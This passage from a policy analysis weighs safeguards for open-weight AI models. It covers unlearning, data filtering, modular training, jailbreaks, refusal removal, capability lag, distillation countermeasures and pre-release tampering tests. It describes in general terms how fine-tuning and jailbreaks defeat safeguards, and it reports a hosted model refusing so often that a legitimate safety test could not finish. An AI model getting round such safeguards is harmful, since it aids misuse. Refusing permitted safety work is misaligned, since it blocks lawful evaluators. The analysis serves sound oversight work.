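Unlearning fails for much the same reason as refusal. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it. Methods applied afterwards seem mostly to suppress the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Researchers have also tried to suppress concepts such as violence directly in a model's internal workings, but Bengio and colleagues say that people who know how to fine-tune a model can often reverse these changes too.

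In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates hostile fine-tuning while training the model and adjusts the weights so that the same attack later achieves less. This may make attacks take more effort, but the developer cannot simulate every attack, and an attacker who holds the weights can keep trying new ones in private. Bengio and colleagues consider the protections for open-weight models immature overall.

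Pretraining data filtering removes dangerous material from the text before training starts, so the model never learns it and later tampering has nothing to bring back. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially, holding out more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

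Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. It also removed many harmless documents.

It helps to work out what the attack would cost somebody else. By the same estimate as for training compute, six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the largest attack used

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

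Even for a filtered model, a single data-centre chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish this in about nine hours, and renting it would cost tens of dollars. Assembling the text is harder. Three hundred million tokens amount to a couple of thousand books, and somebody has to know which specialist literature to collect, obtain it and prepare it for training. Reversing unlearning with 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take one three-thousandth as much text. Data filtering therefore means that an attacker has to know the subject, when otherwise a free tool would be enough.

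O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. This is the weakness of the method, since filtering removes the facts but leaves the general ability to explain and combine them. It matters little for a user who does not know which papers to look for. But an expert who already has the papers may want the model mainly for help working through them, and filtering leaves this use largely intact.

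It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to larger models, since a model with 6.9 billion weights is small by current standards. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Larger models may also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. Filtering must work in many languages, and a developer may not discover that it failed until the end of a long and costly training run, and would then have to start again.

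### The result for gpt-oss

OpenAI also applied data filtering to its gpt-oss models, but Wallace and colleagues (2025) found it ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because the developers filtered different data in different ways. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on such details, but the documents developers publish with their models often omit how much data they removed or how much computation they spent on filtering. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell why one attempt worked and the other did not.

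How well filtering works varies partly with what is removed. Removing the material on a whole scientific or engineering field from the training data seems to leave a lasting gap. Filtering works less well against simple tendencies, such as offensive language, and against narrow scientific topics. This is probably because a model can learn an insult, or a willingness to answer a question, from very little text, while competence in a field takes a lot.

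Ethayarajh raised a different objection, telling the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge could be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using it for a malicious purpose. For example, a model that knows nothing about toxins may not recognise a question about them as suspicious. This is a drawback in a hosted model, because the developer wants the model to detect misuse. It matters less in a downloadable model, because users can switch off refusals anyway and leaving out the knowledge gives more durable protection.

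The difference between the two results matters more for a safeguard mandate than either result alone. A developer could comply with a duty to filter training data and still release a model with little lasting protection. A regulator would therefore need to know how the finished model performed after a serious attempt to restore what the filtering had removed.

### Modular training

Filtering also has a commercial drawback, because it leaves the developer with a single model that lacks the filtered knowledge even for users with a good reason to want it, such as vaccine researchers. The software company AE Studio and Anthropic worked in 2026 on modular training, in which the developer tries to confine what the model learns from dangerous material to a separate part of the weights. The developer can then delete that part from the version it publishes and keep the complete version on its own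 servers for customers it has checked.

If the separation is clean, the published file resembles one trained on filtered data, because nobody can recover the deleted weights from it. If some of the knowledge has leaked into the rest of the model, fine-tuning may restore it quickly, so a developer would have to test the published version as thoroughly as any other model. Modular training also has the main weakness of filtering, which is that a user can still put the missing facts in the prompt. It also creates a valuable new target for thieves, because the complete version still exists and a stolen copy would include the knowledge removed from the published one.

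*Guardrails Under Test* sets a higher goal, a model in which refusal and ability are so closely linked that removing one would destroy the other. According to the article, no open-weight laboratory has convincingly shown such a model in public, and few people fund attempts to build one on any scale.

### Why biology is easier than cybersecurity

All these designs depend on separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. In biology this is difficult but often possible. The material that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous is a fairly small, specialised literature, and most users of a general-purpose model never need it. A model trained without it can still help a student with genetics or a doctor with a diagnosis.

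In cybersecurity, harmful knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge. To repair a weakness in a program, a defender has to find it and often has to show that an attack on it would work. An attacker takes the same steps and then uses the result on someone else's computer. Most of the skill involved comes from understanding code in general, and the ability to write code is among the main reasons people pay for these models. Bengio and colleagues give this as an example of how safety can conflict with commercial aims. If a developer filtered out everything useful to a hacker, few programmers would want the model.

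Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive hacking among the abilities for which nobody yet knows whether filtering can help. Refusal, the other built-in safeguard, also has trouble here because a technical request often gives no sign of what the person means to do with the result. Hosted providers can partly get around this by reserving their strongest tools for security firms whose identity they have checked, and by watching for activity that looks like an attack on a real target. Releasing the weights gives up these external safeguards, and the loss is especially large for hacking, where built-in safeguards work least well.

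Some defenders want a capable model without such controls, as Hugging Face did after the attack on its servers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. Graphistry, a security company that had tested GLM-5.2, said it was the first open-weight model the company would recommend for work close to the standard of the best hosted models.

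### Hosted and open-weight models compared

GLM-5.2 has become the main test case for comparing the safeguards of open-weight and hosted models. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish one of its tests.

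The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers it rented. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as building an attack program or evading defences. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Even the best of these tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

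The model behaved differently when CAISI gave it work to do. In ten tasks, it received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to build a working attack on it, over as many as 300 exchanges, and it never refused. In biology, it answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models that CAISI had tested.

SaferAI's result and CAISI's are compatible if GLM-5.2 has mainly learned to refuse requests that openly state a bad intention. A request for help breaking into a company's network makes its purpose obvious, while a request to exploit a flaw in a test program could come from an attacker or a defender. A moderately careful criminal would make the second kind of request. The same pattern appeared in Kimi K3. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a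 government body that tests advanced models, in which the safeguards on Moonshot's own hosted version did not stop the model from trying to develop attacks. Hosting a model therefore does not guarantee strong safeguards, because the provider must also choose to install them.

In these comparisons, CAISI tested the American models with their providers' external safeguards switched on and GLM-5.2 without any, because a person who downloads GLM-5.2 would have none. The results fairly compare what users encounter, but they do not show whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than Anthropic does. CAISI also warns that its results are a lower bound on how easy GLM-5.2 is to misuse. It tested only prompts and did not try to alter the weights to remove refusals, which a determined user would do first.

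Skilled people can defeat hosted safeguards too, but this has become harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful biology questions on the earlier model, and more than seven hours on the later one. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The improvement was in biology, where developers had concentrated their efforts, and may not extend to other kinds of misuse.

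Even so, providers of hosted models have raised the work needed to defeat their best safeguards from minutes to hours, while a free tool has cut the time needed to remove refusals from an open-weight model to minutes. Providers can also block a known jailbreak for every user of a hosted model, so attackers have to find another.

Strong safeguards also obstruct some lawful work. SaferAI was carrying out a legitimate safety test of Claude Opus 4.7 and could not complete it.

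### Measuring what a safeguard adds

Nearly every model described here would satisfy a law that requires only that a model have safeguards, including GLM-5.2 and the version of Llama 3.3 whose safeguards a newspaper removed in ten minutes. A better measure is how much more money, skill and time a particular adversary needs because of the safeguards. The table gives rough estimates based on the evidence above. The entries for states rest more on judgement than on tests.

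| Safeguard | Casual user | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter published alongside the weights | Almost nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Trained refusals | A search for a stripped copy | Minutes to days, and at most a few hundred dollars | Nothing worth counting |
| Unlearning | A search for a stripped copy | About 100 examples and someone who can fine-tune | Nothing worth counting |
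| Dangerous biology left out of training | Probably a lot, since the user must find and understand the missing material | A specialist, and either a large collection of technical text or the right documents for the prompt | Little, since it has its own experts and literature |
| Several layers of safeguards on a hosted model | A lot, with the risk of losing the account | Hours or more of expert work, repeated after each repair | Some, though it may be able to steal a model or train its own |

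The first column depends heavily on the second, because one group can strip a model's safeguards and share the result. The tool maker's figures of 3,500 models and 13 million downloads average about 3,700 downloads per model. Even if each model had cost $200 to strip, that would be about five cents per download. Downloads are not the same as users, and most of these users may have had no harmful purpose, but the low cost per download explains why a safeguard that looks reasonable against one attacker can offer very little protection across a whole population. Such sharing has led to real harm with image generators, where altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

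If one group restored the missing biology to a filtered model and published the result, casual users could download that too. But restoring it would take specialist knowledge and a large body of text, so fewer people could do it than could remove a chatbot's refusals. The result would also be more plainly dangerous than a chatbot that no longer refuses, so a repository would have a stronger reason to take it down. Data filtering is therefore the built-in safeguard most worth mandating for open-weight models with serious biological capabilities. This conclusion relies heavily on experiments with small models and on the assumption that the developer filters well.

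A mandate that used this measure would specify the adversary and the budget. It might require a developer to show that a team with a certain amount of money, a few weeks and a stated level of expertise could not restore a dangerous ability. Toh and Jain propose something close to this when they say the test that matters for any open-weight release is whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. The legislator would still have to choose the budget. Nearly every model would pass if the budget were small, but if it were as large as a state's, every model would fail and the rule would amount to a ban on open release.

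The result of such a test would also go out of date. Removing refusals required a research team in 2023, but a free program could do it in 2026, and defences that are strong today may become just as easy to remove. The developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded, so the safeguards in those copies can only weaken as attacks improve.

The availability of other models, which the developer doesn't control, also limits what any safeguard can add. An adversary never has to spend more on breaking one model than it would cost to switch to an equally capable, less protected one. Even if a developer made its own model very expensive to misuse for hacking, from June 2026 a criminal group could still have downloaded GLM-5.2, which built attacks in CAISI's tests without anyone having to remove a safeguard.

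## How long a restricted capability stays restricted

Safeguards on a hosted model can keep a capability from people only until they can download an equally capable model. According to estimates made in 2025 and 2026, a capability appears in an open-weight model about three to ten months after it first appears in a hosted one, depending on the skill and the period. After that, a mandate on hosted models mostly affects people who don't know about the open-weight alternative or don't want to use it.

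### Measuring the lag

To estimate the lag, researchers give hosted and open-weight models the same tests and compare release dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple definition:

lag = D − T

The lag is the time between the date a hosted model first reached or exceeded an open-weight model's score and the date the open-weight model was released. In June 2026, the lag was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a general index of model ability.

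This measure covers only past lags. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long open-weight developers would take to reach 60. Past lags are a fair guide to the next one if hosted models improve steadily, but may be a very poor one after a sudden jump.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by four months on average since January. The difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was three months, so there is little sign of a trend over that period. Earlier, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4.

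Hacking is the best-measured dangerous skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models in 2026 and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2, one of the two models, did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a hosted model released nearly seven months before it.

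AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and because a model may stall due to poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

Lyptus Research also estimated the lag for hacking, at about 5.7 months, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The newest estimate, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

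| Estimate | Skill tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ, so the last two rows do not show that the lag grew between July and October. None of these estimates covers biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities.

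### Why a benchmark lag may mislead

Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Epoch AI's average from four months to nearly eight. The correction is rough, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and a badly hosted model looks weaker than it is. AISI's results may also overstate the gap, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

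The skill being measured can matter even more. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It showed no lag on that test, although it was half a year behind on Epoch AI's broader index.

An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method of using it to break in. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that the security company Semgrep found GLM-5.2 slightly better than Anthropic's coding tool at detecting one common type of flaw. But Semgrep's Drew Dennison said that no open-weight model came close to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest hacking model, at producing exploits.

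In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart CAISI found the same weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3. They tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the test, which gives credit for partial progress, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any program on the target. The best hosted models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A score that counts partial progress can therefore make an open-weight model seem to be catching up when it still can't do what a criminal most needs.

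An average score can also understate the danger. Kimi K3 usually stalled about halfway through AISI's simulated network attack, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Repeated attempts can be cheap. AISI estimated that a full run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the hosted models in the comparison. But failed attempts on a real network might alert its defenders, and the simulation has no defenders.

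Sudden jumps in capability can also make an average lag unreliable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimates that Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability. If open-weight models had kept following that trend four months behind, they would have needed about eleven months to match Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which developed Mythos, expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

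By November 2026, the gap between a restricted model and a downloadable one was small on at least one test. The evaluation company Vals had models break into two simulated corporate systems, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* gives the results. An OpenAI model available only to approved customers achieved about 81% of the objectives, and a downloadable DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder system, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model achieved 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. These tests measure moving through a network, so they do not establish that DeepSeek could match Mythos at writing exploits.

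### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Suppose that every leading laboratory kept its weights private. The capability would still spread, because training a model to a given level gets cheaper as developers find better methods and chips improve. A simple formula describes this:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

C₀ is the cost when the first developer reaches the capability, t is the number of years since then, and g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. To find how long the cost takes to fall to some lower amount C, solve for t:

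t = ln(C₀ / C) / ln(g)

If a capability first cost $100 million to train, a group with $1 million could train it once the cost had fallen by a factor of 100. If the cost falls threefold each year, this takes ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years. It takes about 2.6 years if the cost falls sixfold each year and about 1.7 years if it falls sixteenfold.

These three rates are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range, because the true rate is hard to measure. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a rough check. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023. The version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 took about 4 × 10²⁴, roughly a fifth as much. This suggests that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of at least 2.1 a year over those 2.2 years. The true rate should be higher because R1 was much better than GPT-4, scoring 142 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-4's 126.

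But another pair of models gives a very different result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored the same as this version of R1, and Epoch AI thinks Claude took about eight times as much compute to train. Training methods in general did not become eight times as efficient in three months, so the difference probably comes from the two companies' choices, what DeepSeek had learned from other developers' models, and errors in the estimates. A rate calculated from a few such pairs can't be precise, and the formula also assumes that the rate stays constant.

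Even the fastest of the three rates gives a delay of 1.7 years, much longer than the measured lag, so falling costs are not the main reason the lag is so short. Open-weight models catch up within months because a few well-funded developers spend far more than $1 million on training and then publish the weights. If all of them stopped publishing, the formula suggests that small groups would stay behind for years, though not indefinitely. The delay might be even longer, since the cost of training leaves out failed experiments and the difficulty of hiring people who know how to train models.

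### The effect on compute thresholds

The same arithmetic applies to laws that use a compute threshold. The table shows how long it takes for the compute required for a capability to fall from 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The yearly fall in required compute is g.

| Yearly fall (g) | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years |
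| 16 | 10 months |

A capability that only a regulated model had in one year may thus appear a year or two later in a model that neither law covers automatically. Epoch AI's data suggest that this has already happened. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. It scored 148 on the index, far above GPT-4, which exceeded the EU threshold. It also scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, for which Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 86 times as much. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but Grok 4 would exceed the EU threshold even if the estimate were ten times too high.

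The European Commission can individually place a model like Kimi K2.5 in the stricter tier. Legislators could also divide the threshold by the factor g each year, but they would need to know g. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold after two years would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ if g were 3, and 2.8 × 10²⁴ if g were 6. Only the lower of these would cover Kimi K2.5. Lowering the threshold would also apply the law to more small developers, most of whose models would pose no unusual danger.

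How serious this erosion is depends on the threshold's purpose. A fixed threshold can still identify the developers likely to reach a new capability first, since they usually train the largest models, but it works much less well for covering every model that has a capability already known to be dangerous.

### How much distillation shortens the lag

A model can learn from a stronger one through distillation. It can learn how to divide a programming task into steps, when to use a search tool and, if the stronger model's reasoning is visible, how to work through a problem. The laboratory doing the copying still needs a good model of its own and the chips to train it, and it can learn only from the answers the stronger model gives.

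In its accusations of February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, which concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic says it caught this campaign while MiniMax was still training its model, and that MiniMax redirected its questions to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If that is right, MiniMax got access to the new capability within a day, and the rest of the lag came from collecting answers, training and testing.

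Anthropic says it identified the three companies it accused from technical data attached to the requests, and that in Moonshot's case the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. The public has only Anthropic's description of this evidence. Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where the boundary with standard industry practice lies.

In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that distillation can bring Chinese laboratories within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but it fits the measured lags. The lag might not be much longer without distillation, because these laboratories also do capable research of their own.

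Distillation may also spread some skills more slowly than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. One possible reason is that hosted models often refuse to write exploits, so a laboratory that trains on their answers gets few good examples. If so, safeguards on hosted models would delay a dangerous skill in open-weight models even as general ability spread. The test alone can't confirm this, since Moonshot may have put less effort into teaching the model to hack.

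*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's October 2026 countermeasures against distillation. One stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, because doing so could expose Claude's reasoning. Another prevents older Claude models from reading the reasoning of newer ones, so that distillers can't use a less protected model to get at a better protected one. A two-stage detector, which Anthropic says has a false alarm rate below 0.1%, looks for attempts to collect answers in bulk. The company also reduces suspected distillers' quotas, closes their accounts and charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful.

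Anthropic acknowledged that these measures reduce its revenue and may disrupt legitimate users. It warns on its help page that some software built on Claude may need changes, including programs that shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier parts.

The reported cut of 90 to 99 per cent in the reasoning text that distillers obtain would probably delay them by weeks or a few months, unless most leading providers adopt similar defences. If the yield per request fell by the same proportion, a laboratory would need ten times as many requests to collect the same text after a 90 per cent cut, and a hundred times as many after a 99 per cent cut. A rich company might pay for ten times as many but would struggle to pay for a hundred times as many, especially if Anthropic charged for failed requests. But the measures that hide reasoning leave final answers available, and only the detector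 and the account bans protect those. Distillers can also turn to other providers or buy logs of real users' conversations.

Withholding a model from the general public should delay copying for longer, because a distiller can't collect answers from a model it can't access. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners. But withholding a model also makes most lawful users wait. Limits on chip sales could also lengthen the delay, by slowing the training that distillers still have to do.

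### Theft of weights

Theft could reduce the lag to almost nothing, because the thief gets a model that is already trained. A leak can have the same effect. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so casual users and most criminals would not get access to it. A leak like LLaMA's does give them access. RAND estimates that introducing the security controls it proposes would take six to twelve months, which is longer than most estimates of the lag. A laboratory that starts on them only after discovering a dangerous capability may therefore finish when an equal model is already public.

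### Using the delay to prepare

Even a temporary restriction on a capability may be worthwhile for the time it gains. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called this time an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay. In this view, governments and companies should expect dangerous capabilities to spread, and should use the time after the first laboratory reaches one to strengthen society's defences.

In their work on compute efficiency and the diffusion of AI capabilities, Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that more efficient training lets smaller groups reach capabilities that only the largest developers used to have. The largest developers benefit from the same improvements and move further ahead, so they will usually discover a new danger first and can warn others or help them prepare.

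The argument depends on defenders making good use of the time. The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gave large companies early access to Mythos Preview from April 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares the software flaws these companies disclosed with those disclosed by Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic does not serve. According to figures in Mediafax, the 13 Glasswing companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have, or about 36 extra per company each month. Discoveries by their own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32.

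At that rate, the 13 companies would disclose nearly 1,900 additional flaws in four months:

13 × 36 × 4 = 1,872

The true effect may be smaller. Anthropic chose the companies, which may have differed from the Chinese firms in other ways. In a comparison with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, which would make the total about 600. The increase still appeared when the researchers accounted separately for the companies' use of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the study counts disclosed flaws, which help defenders only if somebody fixes them and users install the fixes.

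Repairs can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security repairs into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The repairs were public but had not yet reached users, and a careful reader can work out from a repair where the flaw was. If AI helps companies publish repairs faster but not deliver them faster, attackers get more of these opportunities. Restricting the best hosted models wouldn't have prevented this, since GLM-5.3 has open weights.

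In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had advanced so far that the debate about restricting Mythos no longer mattered. The following month, Kimi K3 failed to complete a single exploit, which suggests that this claim was premature. At that point the restriction still kept a valuable skill from most attackers, and the Glasswing companies were using the time. By autumn, GLM-5.3's exploits and DeepSeek's results in the Vals test had made Uren's case considerably stronger.

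Open-weight developers can add to the lag by delaying a full release themselves. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, who used it in controlled environments. Such a delay also gives defenders early access to the model that attackers will later have. However, Z.ai did this voluntarily, and a competitor could release a similar model without a delay.

Whether four months is enough depends on the defender. A large software company with early access to a strong model can find and repair many flaws in that time. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff may not be able to install the repairs. As Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Glasswing is a favourable test of the argument because its members are among the companies best able to use the time.

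Defending against biological misuse is harder still. Anthropic warned in its July statement that a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against that virus would take years even in the best case. The company has an interest in how people see such risks, but the comparison is reasonable, since developing, producing and distributing a vaccine takes physical work that better software can't compress into four months. Nobody has measured the lag in biology, so four months may also be the wrong figure. Governments would therefore have to start on most biological defences before any laboratory had the capability, and pay for them without knowing when it would arrive.

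## Testing a model before its weights are released

Until the weights of an open-weight model are public, its developer has full control over it and can retrain it, restrict who gets it or keep it private. A law can require any of these steps. Once the weights are published, the developer can't withdraw them as it could a hosted model, so the assessment has to be right before release.

### Testing what people could turn the model into

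Evaluators usually send a model prompts and grade its answers. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that this method cannot fully measure the realistic risks of an open-weight model, because users can alter its weights as well as the prompts. Even for the unaltered model, prompting gives only a lower bound on the worst behaviour, since a tester who finds no harmful answer may have missed a prompt that produces one.

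A passing result also applies only to the version the evaluators tested. Toh and Jain point out that a model can pass while its derivatives would fail, and that no mechanism exists for testing those derivatives before people use them. Each generation of modified copies can move further from the original. Before an open-weight model is released, testers therefore have to remove its refusals, train it on dangerous tasks, give it suitable tools and measure what the modified model can do.

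Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while letting it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below the "High" level of danger in its own safety policy.

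*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Other open-weight models of the time scored about as well, and the best open and closed models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add to what open-weight models could do in biology, and the company released the model.

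That decision relied on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. The comparison is reasonable, but evaluators often disagree about the baseline, and a series of small additions can become a large one. Suppose that a rule lets each new open-weight model exceed the best existing one by 5% on some measure of dangerous ability. After ten releases, the permitted level would have risen by 63%:

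1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

Each developer in a series of releases could correctly claim to have added little risk. A regulator that uses marginal risk would therefore also need a fixed limit, or a baseline that stays the same for several releases.

OpenAI asked outsiders, including METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its test. Scores exceeded the baseline on three of four biology tests, so METR considered the fourth, ProtocolQA, especially important in deciding whether a model belonged at the "High" level. It recommended extra checks on that test. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR thought the company had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. The review probably improved the test, but OpenAI chose which advice to follow and whether to release the model.

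Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review published by RAND, proposed evaluation practices that they consider proportionate to the particular risks of open weights. They then examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Developers had followed all of the first four practices (PE1 to PE4) for only one family, and for most families they had followed none of the practices. The review assessed the evaluations and not the danger of the models, so a family with a poor result may still be harmless.

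### What a passing result can establish

Even a thorough test gives limited reassurance. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

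An invented example gives an idea of the problem. Suppose that testers make 100 independent attempts to get a workable attack plan from an altered model, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 3%, this would still happen about one time in twenty:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

At that rate, if 1,000 people later made one attempt each, about 30 would succeed. The provider of a hosted model could respond to the first success it noticed, but the developer of a downloadable model would have had to find the weakness during the original 100 attempts.

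The choice of adversary affects the result just as much. A model that adds nothing for a trained virologist may greatly help a capable chemist with no background in viruses. Zhang proposes that developers describe the adversary before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly publish trial plans in advance. A developer that had committed to testing against a well-funded group with six months could not later report a test against an amateur with little time instead.

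Tse and colleagues recommend a wider safety margin for open-weight models. Their framework has "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early signs that a model is approaching one. If a hosted model crosses a yellow line, restricted access and external safeguards can still reduce the risk. Because an open-weight model has little of this protection, they want its developer to act at a lower level of measured capability. How much lower depends on where people will use the model, who might attack with it, what it enables them to do and how well society could withstand the attack. Z.AI helped write the proposal even though its own releases would face the stricter thresholds.

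### Deciding what happens after a failure

Testing a model changes little if the developer may release the weights whatever the result. The rule has to specify what happens after each result before anyone knows which company it will inconvenience.

| Response | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Keeps the weights private while it repairs the model or defenders prepare | Another developer may publish an equal model first |
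| Staged access | Gives the model to selected users first, usually on its own servers | Early users may not try what later attackers will try |
| Weaker version | Publishes weights that lack the dangerous ability | Fine-tuning may restore the ability, so the new version needs its own test |
| No release | Offers the model only as a hosted service | Lawful users lose the benefits of open weights, and the file could still leak |

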